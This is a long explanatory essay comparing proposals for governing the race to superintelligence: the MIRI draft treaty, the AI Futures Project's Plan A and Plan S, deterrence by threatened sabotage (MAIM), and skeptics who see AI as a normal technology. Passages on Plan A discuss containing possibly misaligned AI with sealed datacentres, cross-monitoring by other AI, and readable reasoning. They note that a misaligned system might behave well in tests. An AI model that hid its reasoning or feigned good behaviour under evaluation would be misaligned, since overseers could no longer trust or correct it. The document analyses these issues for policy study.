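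Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has major drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, industry and investors would lose money, inspectors might learn secrets, and everyone would miss out on useful AI. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and monitor chips. They reply that racing is more likely to end in tyranny, since between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence.

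Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause until AI becomes dangerous, as many people would prefer. They say that nobody can predict when that will happen, and that a pause gets harder once a dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to control how people used AI as well as what they trained, which would take much more intrusive monitoring. The draft is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, but that aim is already going out of date because AI systems now do some of that research. An agreement signed today would have to restrict what those systems could work on, or they could help find the better algorithms that the draft is meant to suppress.

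### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the race for superintelligence ends in disaster. Critics complained that it offered no way to avoid that outcome. *Plan A*, by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four colleagues, responds to that criticism. The project's announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" and the least bad plan the group knows of.

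Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario's main assumption is that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country is meant to behave realistically, including by trying to take advantage of the United States.

The story begins with the United States on course to reach superintelligence in 2030. AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president offers China a deal. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race. Both countries declare their datacentres and temporarily stop training new models. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move almost all chips, old and new, into datacentres that each side's auditors can inspect.

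Training resumes in the early 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build the models and sell access to them, but both governments keep the models' abilities below a shared limit, which the governments raise together. Each country regulates its own companies, without a single world regulator, and can see how the others regulate theirs.

This arrangement depends on "total research transparency". Companies would have to publish their algorithms and the code they use to train models. They would keep the finished weights secret, because a thief or a terrorist could strip out a model's safeguards and a covert project could use the model to speed up its own research.

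Kokotajlo gives several reasons for this in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Outside experts could spot unsafe methods, and safety researchers could build on each other's work. The public could find out what values a company was putting into its models, which would make it harder for a chief executive or a president to build an army of AI systems with hidden loyalties. Other companies and countries could catch up, so that no small group controlled the best AI. He also hopes that companies would invest less in better algorithms, since competitors could copy them at once.

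Publication also helps anyone who wants to cheat. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the scenario's co-authors, estimates that covert projects could use about 38 per cent of all progress in AI under full transparency. The figure would be about 7 per cent if governments instead cut auditors and researchers off almost entirely from the outside world, but the public would then learn practically nothing about whether the models were safe. The co-author would accept the larger leak to get better decisions about safety.

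Scher and colleagues want to stop progress in both chips and algorithms. Plan A would have most progress come from building more chips while regulators hold back algorithms, because chips are easier to guard than ideas and governments can destroy them if the deal collapses. To make the chips easier to destroy, each country would build its new datacentres where it could not defend them against the other, which Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction.

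Extra chips would also let companies accept a "safety tax", the efficiency lost by choosing a safer method. For example, current models often write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and people can read this for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasoned entirely in numbers might be more efficient, but people could not easily follow its reasoning. Under Plan A, the two countries could ban that design and use more chips to reach the same level of ability.

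In 2035 the countries pause increases in the limit on AI capability, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. The plan is based on the view that people could keep such systems under control even if some were misaligned. The systems would run in sealed datacentres with connections too slow to copy out their weights, and AI from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. The countries pause at this level because these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

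Vast numbers of these systems would then work on alignment. The first task would be to make them honest enough to trust with the rest of the research. They would then look for new kinds of AI that people could properly understand, or even prove safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do this alone in ten years, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might need only a few.

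By 2040 in the scenario, the researchers have succeeded. The governments give aligned AI systems final control over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders still run ordinary policy. Development of superintelligence then restarts. The scenario uses 2040 partly to keep the story moving, and the pause could have gone on indefinitely if the researchers had not succeeded.

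The proposal would slow the approach to superintelligence, but people living through it would still see rapid change. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed it up too broadly as a call to "slow everything down". Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the proposal's scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent in a year in the early 2030s. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the government supports the rest with a share of the wealth that AI produces.

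Plan A doesn't propose going more slowly, mainly because the deal might fall apart. Alexander compares it to the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons for decades but have now lapsed, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted about two years. One Plan A author puts the chance that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years at about 50 per cent. A long delay would also give a covert project more time, and would let chips and algorithms improve until people could train dangerous AI on hardware too small to find. Alexander adds that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so delay carries risks even if the treaty holds.

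*Five counterintuitive insights*, by a co-author of Plan A, gives a 95 per cent chance of a great future if countries carry out a ten-year version of the plan well. It puts the chance at 50 per cent for a ten-year slowdown that limits compute with no exception for safety research, and at 20 per cent with no slowdown. Kokotajlo, another co-author, is less hopeful and puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under Plan A. These are personal estimates. Because the 95 per cent assumes that the plan is carried out well, a reader who also accepts the 50 per cent chance that the deal breaks down should expect much less from signing it.

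### Plan S

The scenario's harder alternative is Plan S, short for "Shut It All Down". Countries would freeze frontier AI capabilities at their existing level, spend several years working out a safe way forward, and only then resume development. It is close in spirit to the MIRI draft. The authors consider it a serious option and have said it might even be better than Plan A.

*Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* (2026) quotes a passage comparing a shutdown (Plan S) with a joint slowdown (Plan A). Plan S is better if the deal is likely to last and more capable AI would add more danger than help. Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and people can safely use more capable AI to solve alignment. The passage leans towards Plan A because even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade, leaving countries racing again with less to show for the delay. Safety research done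 on weak models also might not apply to later ones, just as work done before the transformer might have been of little use afterwards.

Scher and colleagues disagree mainly about whether AI can do alignment research. Early human-level systems might not be good enough to solve the problem, and systems that were good enough would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to be able to trust the results, or get useful work from systems they could not trust. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thinks researchers working with AI would probably settle on wrong answers. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes Soares as doubting that the plan would work as written, but hoping it might produce evidence alarming enough to move governments to Plan S.

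Nobody can settle this argument yet, because it concerns systems that do not exist. Plan A would at least provide some evidence, because researchers would study each generation of AI before governments raised the ceiling. But a misaligned system might still behave well in tests, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, so good results would be weaker evidence than bad ones.

Plan S would let chip factories keep expanding, although slowly and under strict regulation. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's *AI 2040* discussion objected that this could make the shutdown harmful overall, because if the deal ended after chips had improved and become cheaper for decades, the race would resume much faster than before.

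Another critic wants governments to destroy much of the stock of chips, the factories and the lithography machines. If the deal broke down, the critic thinks countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, which would leave time to negotiate another deal. One of Plan A's authors replied in the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but cautioned that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of AI datacentres, could be very powerful in a world that had destroyed them.

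### How the two designs differ

| | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI | No training above 10²⁴ calculations | A shared ceiling on ability, which rises to top-human level by 2035 |
| Chips | Monitored clusters, mainly for running existing models | Rapid growth in audited datacentres |
| Research on better algorithms | Illegal if it leads towards superintelligence | Public, with regulators slowing it and banning some methods |
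| Duration | As long as necessary, possibly decades | About ten years, with an option to extend |
| Who decides | The United States and China by consensus, each with a veto | National regulators, with governments bargaining over disputes |

A limit on computation would be easier to administer than a limit on ability, because inspectors can count calculations, whereas regulators would have to measure ability and would often disagree about the result. But people fear what models can do, and the number of calculations becomes a less reliable guide to that each year.

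Both designs would let governments learn a great deal about how people use AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, warns that if the whole economy ran on monitored AI, officials could read almost anything. Plan A includes privacy rules for some uses, but its elaborate safeguards against cheating do not protect those rules, and the two governments could easily agree to drop them. One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would be worse in most of the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. That is a fair comparison with a race for superintelligence, but it gives neither government a reason to keep the privacy rules.

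### Who settles a dispute

The same critique argues that Plan A is incomplete. The plan explains in detail how the two countries would watch each other's datacentres and destroy them if the deal failed, but not how they would decide what to allow.

The critic's example comes from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Because research is public, the whole world soon knows. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because safety tests before release would be almost worthless if a model could gain new abilities in use. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who shout, bargain and threaten. Xi finally agrees to a ban as long as it also applies to the United States. Countries in the scenario generally ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with their votes "weighted by bargaining clout".

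The critic points out that countries usually sign agreements to avoid this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization has a procedure for settling disputes that is supposed to reach a different result than a contest of strength would. The critic sees no reason to expect bargaining without such a procedure to produce wise decisions, as it does in the scenario. The critic also suspects that the scenario lacks one because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

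A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The co-author added that transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would be a clear improvement on the present, even if governments had to work out the rest as they went.

The critic objected that leaders would be less willing to sign, because they would be giving a rival the power to cripple their economy without knowing what might lead it to do so. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides whether missiles are in the air. There is no such signal for dangerous AI research, so leaders would have to rely on experts who disagree.

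In his interview, Kokotajlo imagines something like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than a treaty that leaders sign and leave to run. The two countries cooperated despite distrusting and spying on each other, but they were fighting a common enemy that both could see. It is much less certain that the United States and China would both see AI that way.

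Under the decision procedure Scher and colleagues propose, a restriction stays unless both countries agree to lift it, which suits a halt. But either country could also veto a tighter limit, and tighter limits would be necessary if some research continued despite the ban and produced better algorithms. Plan A needs agreement much more often, because every new method could start another dispute, and companies everywhere would already have the details while the two countries argued.

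### Dangerous research would continue

Another objection to Plan A is that it controls datacentres but lets people keep discovering and publishing better algorithms. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion expects someone to find a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, after which controlling large datacentres would no longer help. The critic would limit advanced research to people with security clearances and make it a crime to share the results, much as the American government restricts knowledge of nuclear weapons. The United States and China would each place officials in the other's laboratories, so that neither suspected the other of using secrecy to get ahead.

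Defenders of the plan replied that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, through regulation and by removing the profit from trade secrets. The critic doubted that profit mattered so much, since Google published the transformer for anyone to use and researchers have given away many other important discoveries. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, has accepted part of this argument. According to a participant in the discussion, Dean said on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

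That puts a heavy burden on regulators. A participant in the same discussion imagined an Indian company publishing an incomplete account of a new training method. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff and dozens of other complaints, and by the time it acts, companies in several countries have copied the method. The participant guessed that this kind of regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and was far more confident that governments could control chips and factories.

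One author replied that limiting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. The author was open to stricter rules if governments were willing to adopt them and could reduce the harm. Another participant pointed out a different problem with the critic's proposal. If only the American and Chinese governments knew a very efficient algorithm, each could secretly run a superintelligence, and each would have to trust the other not to.

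Scher and colleagues' ban on research would reduce the chance of such a discovery, but only if governments could supervise thousands of researchers for decades. Under Plan A, governments could respond to a moderate algorithmic improvement by lowering the limit on companies' compute. Neither design would work well against an algorithm that made dangerous AI possible on a few ordinary computers.

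## The case for deterring rivals by threat of sabotage

Scher and colleagues would allow sabotage as a last resort against a country that pursued superintelligence outside their treaty. Other strategists would start by threatening sabotage, because a government can do that without anyone else's agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known version in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to achieving it.

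### Why a state would make the threat

If Chinese or Russian officials saw an American project approaching superintelligence, they would face two dangers. The United States might gain overwhelming power, perhaps even over a nuclear-armed rival, or it might lose control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a rival to try to stop the project before anyone finds out which will happen.

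An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not help much, since nobody could enforce it afterwards. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even America's allies would have reason to worry about an accident.

Both dangers are greatest during what Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. This is therefore the activity they most want states to deter. They distinguish it from research in which AI assists people, which is already routine.

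The threat would come in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. A rival would begin by spying on the leading state's project to learn how far it had got. It might then interfere covertly, to slow the work without forcing either government into a public confrontation. Open cyberattacks would come next, then kinetic strikes on datacentres, and finally hostilities beyond AI. At each step the leading state could slow down or negotiate, knowing that the next step would be worse. The hope is that a government that foresees this will not start a recursion on its own.

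This is also an argument against the government project that Aschenbrenner predicted. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would be too large to hide, and that its supporters wrongly assume China would let it proceed. They also doubt that countries would keep to a voluntary halt unless each could detect and stop cheating.

### A prediction and a piece of advice

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, separates two claims about MAIM that people often confuse. One is the prediction that states will sabotage dangerous projects, and the other is the recommendation that governments should make this kind of deterrence more stable. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the result would be a disaster.

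Hendrycks and colleagues think the world is already approaching mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because the leading projects are vulnerable and rival states have strong reasons to attack them. They deny calling for attacks, and their wording became more careful in 2025. In March, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* warned that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, and in April the paper changed this to threatening sabotage. The difference is important because states don't have to carry out a threat that works.

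Their advice is meant to make an early or mistaken attack less likely. Governments would explain which activities alarmed them and how they might respond. They would build datacentres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival concluded it had to strike at once. Over time they would add inspections and other technical checks. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a path to an agreement, because states that can already damage each other's projects have a reason to accept verification. Plan A includes an agreed version of the same threat.

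A government that wanted to race would do nearly the opposite. Delaney suggests it would harden its datacentres, spread its training over many sites and publicly commit to severe retaliation. It would also try to convince Chinese leaders that it did not plan to crush their country. Research on verification would be useful under either policy.

### Would China attack, and would Washington back down?

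Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises and puts a probability on each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China tries to stop it.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
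| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

The first premise holds only if an intelligence explosion happens at the right speed. If it is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, China can keep up and has less to fear. Delaney thinks a period of months to years would probably give China time to react. But influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might misread what their spies told them. They might also trust their nuclear weapons to protect them. Delaney thinks dozens of warheads could survive even an early superintelligence's attempt to disable them.

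If Chinese leaders did expect to lose their independence, they would have a strong motive to act. The United States has sometimes overthrown governments that it saw as a threat. Delaney considers whether the United States could reassure China by training its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would accept such a strict limit. But China would have good reasons to hold back. It might expect to steal the finished model and catch up, though it would still need enough chips to run it. It would also fear retaliation, especially if it used long-range missiles, because American commanders could not tell whether a missile launched at a datacentre carried a nuclear warhead.

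Cyberattacks are a normal part of rivalry between states, but a kinetic strike by one nuclear power on another's civilian AI projects would break sharply with existing norms. Those norms may be weakening for datacentres in general. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This is some evidence that governments see datacentres as targets, but weak evidence about whether China would bomb one on American soil.

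The third premise is about American politics. Most Americans would probably prefer a negotiated slowdown to a nuclear war, and China could make a deal easier by limiting its own AI. But politicians might see giving in as weakness, or think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. Putting each premise at 80 per cent would give 51 per cent. On these figures, the first two premises together have a 42 per cent chance of being true, which leaves a 17 per cent chance, not spelled out by Delaney, that China attacks successfully and the United States does not back down. That is about two such cases for every three in which the attacks end in American restraint. Not all of them would be nuclear wars, since the United States might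 simply rebuild somewhere safer.

The calculation leaves out MAIM's best outcome, in which the threat is so convincing that the United States never races and China never attacks. Delaney recognises that an American government might reason this way, but his second premise covers only actual attacks.

Delaney considers whether any of this would be desirable by comparing a war that goes nuclear, a joint slowdown under threat of sabotage, and an American race that China does not interrupt. A person who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, or who strongly objects to sharing the future with the Chinese government, would probably prefer the race.

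### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Many criticisms of MAIM concern how it differs from MAD.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch | Satellites can see a datacentre but not what it is computing |
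| Red line | A nuclear attack is a distinct event | AI takes over research by degrees |
| Speed | A state can wait, because some of its weapons would survive | A state must act before the rival's project succeeds |
| Retaliation | The threat is to strike back | The threat is to strike first |
| Gain from defiance | Both sides expect destruction | A project that survives could bring dominance |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison was only a teaching aid. They think MAIM, which works by preemption, is closer to the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They aim to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on something more stable, rather than to secure permanent peace.

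Jason Ross Arnold warns that states cannot see each other's progress well and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, fear that a state would attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers are real but would exist in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would at least encourage states to share more information.

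Spies may already be able to see a good deal. Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which found that Chinese spies could get at all the new American AI datacentres. The US may see less of China's. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of more than 100,000 while concealing its strengths and weaknesses. Clusters that size would be easy to find but hard to interpret, which is close to the worst combination for anyone deciding whether to attack.

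Delaney lists weaker cyber security among the policies that would support MAIM, since it lets rivals spy on datacentres and gives them an alternative to bombing. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep powerful models out of the hands of terrorists, who may be able to exploit the same weaknesses.

Critics say that MAIM has no clear point at which sabotage would begin. A leading state could add a few more chips and automate a little more research each month, without any single step seeming to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line, and that a threat can work without a precise one. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

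Delaney gives the similar example of Russian pilots, who do not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot them down but are probably more cautious because it might. These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but in both the state under threat at least knows when it has done something provocative. By contrast, a company whose AI systems do 80 per cent of its research one month and 85 per cent the next may think it is carrying on as usual.

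The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees this kind of uncertainty as the main danger. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives makes miscalculation more likely, so faster development could be more stabilising. If she is right, MAIM could prolong the most dangerous period by slowing everyone down. Hendrycks and Khoja would have governments use the extra time to talk, so that each better understood what the other would tolerate.

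David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argues that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. They add that governments could agree on an earlier red line if waiting for a recursion would leave too little time to intervene. But an earlier red line would cover more ordinary research, and a government would find it harder to persuade its own generals, let alone the world, that crossing it justified an attack.

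Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines so that they can retaliate even after being attacked. Peter Wildeford and Delaney objected that MAIM offers no reliable means of retaliation, and that a state might not know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that neither point matters, because the sabotage itself disrupts the project, and the risk of disruption deters a state whether or not it could identify the attacker.

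That reply is only partly convincing. Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to use early acts of sabotage to warn the leader that it has crossed a line. An unexplained datacentre failure can't serve as that warning unless the leader learns who caused it and why. The lack of a survivable threat also gives states a reason to hurry. A country with missile submarines can wait, but one that is losing its ability to sabotage a project, because the leader is fortifying its datacentres or using AI to improve its cyber defences, may decide that it has to act now. Hendrycks and colleagues discourage fortification partly for this reason, but that would not stop AI from improving cyber defence.

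**Gain from defiance.** Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its AI project if it gives in and loses the same project if a rival sabotages it, so it might as well keep going. Abecassis makes much the same objection. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let G be what a government would gain by winning the race, C the extra harm it would suffer from sabotage compared with stopping voluntarily, and p the chance that sabotage succeeds. Racing is worthwhile on average if

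(1 − p) × G > p × C.

If C is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If C is a tenth of G, sabotage needs about a 91 per cent chance of success to deter the government, and if C equals G, it needs only a 50 per cent chance. A rival can strengthen deterrence by making sabotage more reliable, which requires vulnerable datacentres, or by threatening to do more damage, which comes closer to threatening war.

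Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. All of this could buy time, but by then the states would be escalating, and the threat would have failed to prevent the confrontation.

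Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence, and that stopping it would be self-defence. The leader would probably describe its project as medical and commercial research, and that description would be largely true. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand the danger, just as they changed to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

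RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since proposed another approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or restrict it. A country confident that it could withstand a rival's AI would have less reason to attack the rival's datacentres.

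### If China were first

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considered the case in which the United States is behind, the opposite of Delaney's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published his report, *Superpowers and AGI*, in August 2026. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and uses what Stokes calls "informed speculation" to work out how the two governments might behave.

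Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. That would be a problem for any plan to intervene while a rival was on the cusp, since officials might not know which phase they were in.

He also thinks that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A country would have to use it to do valuable things at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that would prove unworkable. He looks at five ways AGI might change the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment, and its effects on politics. His argument weakens the case for an early attack, because the country that was behind might still have time to catch up or adapt. It does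 not directly answer Hendrycks and colleagues, who worry about superintelligence rather than AI at roughly human level. But the longer superintelligence takes to follow AGI, the less reason there is to attack at the first sign of AGI.

One of the report's nine recommendations is to run an exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese effort to build AGI. Others are to set up diplomatic channels with China, to find better ways of tracking progress, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. *Sharper* (2026), the newsletter of the think tank CNAS, summarised the report without mentioning strikes.

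Press accounts were more dramatic. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was fairly close to the report, though its headline left out everything else Stokes had proposed. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quoted Stokes as writing that conventional weapons could destroy datacentres and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, presented strikes as a proposal rather than an option. A week later the technology site TechRadar ran Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), whose headline attributed that demand to Stokes.

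Stokes urged that military strikes be considered, but he did not call for carrying them out. According to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, the report describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. At an online event the following week, he said that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

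An earlier RAND exercise about China reaching AGI first raised the same intelligence problem. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true before they could decide what to do.

The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) reported that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese datacentres, and quoted a description of the idea as extremely reckless. It presented the think tank's report as using a hypothetical technology to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, had also called such strikes "the height of recklessness". Hendrycks and Khoja rely on continuing talks between governments to make vague threats clearer. In this case, a recommendation to hold an exercise was presented to Chinese readers within eight days as a proposal to attack.

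## The case that there is no decisive race to win

Some specialists doubt that superintelligence could soon decide the contest between the United States and China, or end it in disaster. Most people who want a wider lead, a treaty or a threat of sabotage believe it could. The skeptics expect AI to change a great deal, but gradually, as companies and governments learn to use it, and they expect rival countries' models to remain close in ability. If they are right, neither country can win decisively by racing, and a treaty against superintelligence would take enormous effort and address the wrong problem.

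The arguments against a decisive race concern how AI turns into power, how fast rivals copy it and what China is trying to achieve. A reader can accept one without the others, but none of them addresses the fear of misalignment.

### From a better model to a stronger country

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known name in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word did not mean minor. They objected that both optimists and pessimists tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

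In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects. Many AI chief executives score high on potential and low on bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the models down, score the same way. People who want AI to fit around existing professions and rules score low on potential and high on bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously, and this is the missing quadrant.

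Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so they ask whether computer simulations or different regulations could make testing faster. On this reasoning, a country might gain more from reforming its drug regulator than from having a slightly better model.

R. David Edelman, once the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, makes a similar argument about the rivalry with China in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). He says American companies are competing to build the best model while China concentrates on applying AI, which he sees as the source of power. A model that tops every benchmark adds little to a country's strength if it stays in a laboratory or costs more than companies will pay. Edelman says some American companies privately admit to using Chinese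 models for simpler work because these cost 5 per cent as much.

Suppose American models are seven months ahead, but American companies take five years to put a new ability into wide use and Chinese companies take four. China would then reach wide use five months before the United States. Which country gets there first probably differs by industry. Kyle Chan, speaking on the same podcast, expects the United States to stay ahead in software and China to move faster in robots, because Chinese factories both make the parts and buy the machines.

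The argument is harder to make for armies, because the examples above come from business and a government that fears a war may accept risks that a drug regulator would not. Armies, too, have to buy new equipment, test it and train people to use it, so a lead in models would still take time to reach the battlefield. But a cyberattack may need hardly any adoption, since a small team could use a new model on the day it was ready. Chan rejects the idea of a single race but still wants the United States to keep its lead in cyber capabilities, because if China were first to have a model as strong as Mythos, it could try it on American defences.

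### Why a runaway lead looks unlikely

A runaway lead requires a breakthrough that the leader can keep to itself. Drexel (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute, sees little sign of one in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*. Chinese companies have trailed American ones by only months while spending a fraction as much. Drexel points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years, although many of the bomb's builders had expected a lasting advantage. He thinks nuclear diplomacy later did more to win the Cold War.

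The nuclear example is weaker evidence against a decisive race than it looks. Drexel also writes that it would have been catastrophic if America's adversaries had got the bomb first, so he thinks that race was worth winning even though the lead was brief. That four-year lead was also longer than the one Aschenbrenner thinks could decide a war.

Yu Xiaohui, head of a Chinese state research academy, made a bolder claim about copying in a May 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Yu wrote that leading Chinese companies and research teams often match or overtake key technologies within one or two model generations, and that leading models now appear weeks apart. That would put China weeks behind, while the American estimates Edelman mentions range from three to 18 months. Yu may have meant particular techniques rather than whole models, and was also writing to encourage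 a domestic audience.

Chinese developers learn from published research, from models on sale and, according to Anthropic, from distillation. A company that kept its best systems to itself and used them for AI research would give them much less to learn from. China's record of keeping up is therefore good evidence about ordinary competition, but weak evidence about whether it could keep up during an intelligence explosion.

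A long lead might also bring less advantage than the leading country hoped. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of a dozen experts Thompson consulted for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), doubts that superintelligence would bring a "decisive strategic advantage". According to Sheehan, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, fears that China could use superintelligence to destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and make the United States permanently subservient. He says nuclear security specialists find this very hard to believe. Stokes, in his report for CNAS, likewise denied that AGI would automatically bring dominance.

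### What China is aiming for

If China were not trying to reach AGI first, the United States would be racing mainly against itself. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is among the most authoritative public guides to what Beijing wants by 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) examines all 30 of the plan's references to AI. The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, but the new one concentrates on getting industry to use it. It also calls for Chinese-made chips, robots, AI agents and models for particular industries.

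One passage of China's 15th Five-Year Plan commits the government to "exploring pathways" towards AGI. In *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Trivium China interprets the cautious verb as a sign that officials are not convinced that ever larger models are the only route, or do not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general artificial intelligence", without everything Americans associate with AGI.

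In *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, another article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) made a strong case for adoption. They concluded that whoever has the richest uses for AI, and the closest ties between AI and industry, will hold the initiative. They visited a heavy-equipment maker in Shandong where an AI system had cut the time needed to design a production process from weeks to under 72 hours. Chan describes the Chinese attitude as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled": officials take AI very seriously and want it used everywhere, but they don't expect a single moment that changes everything.

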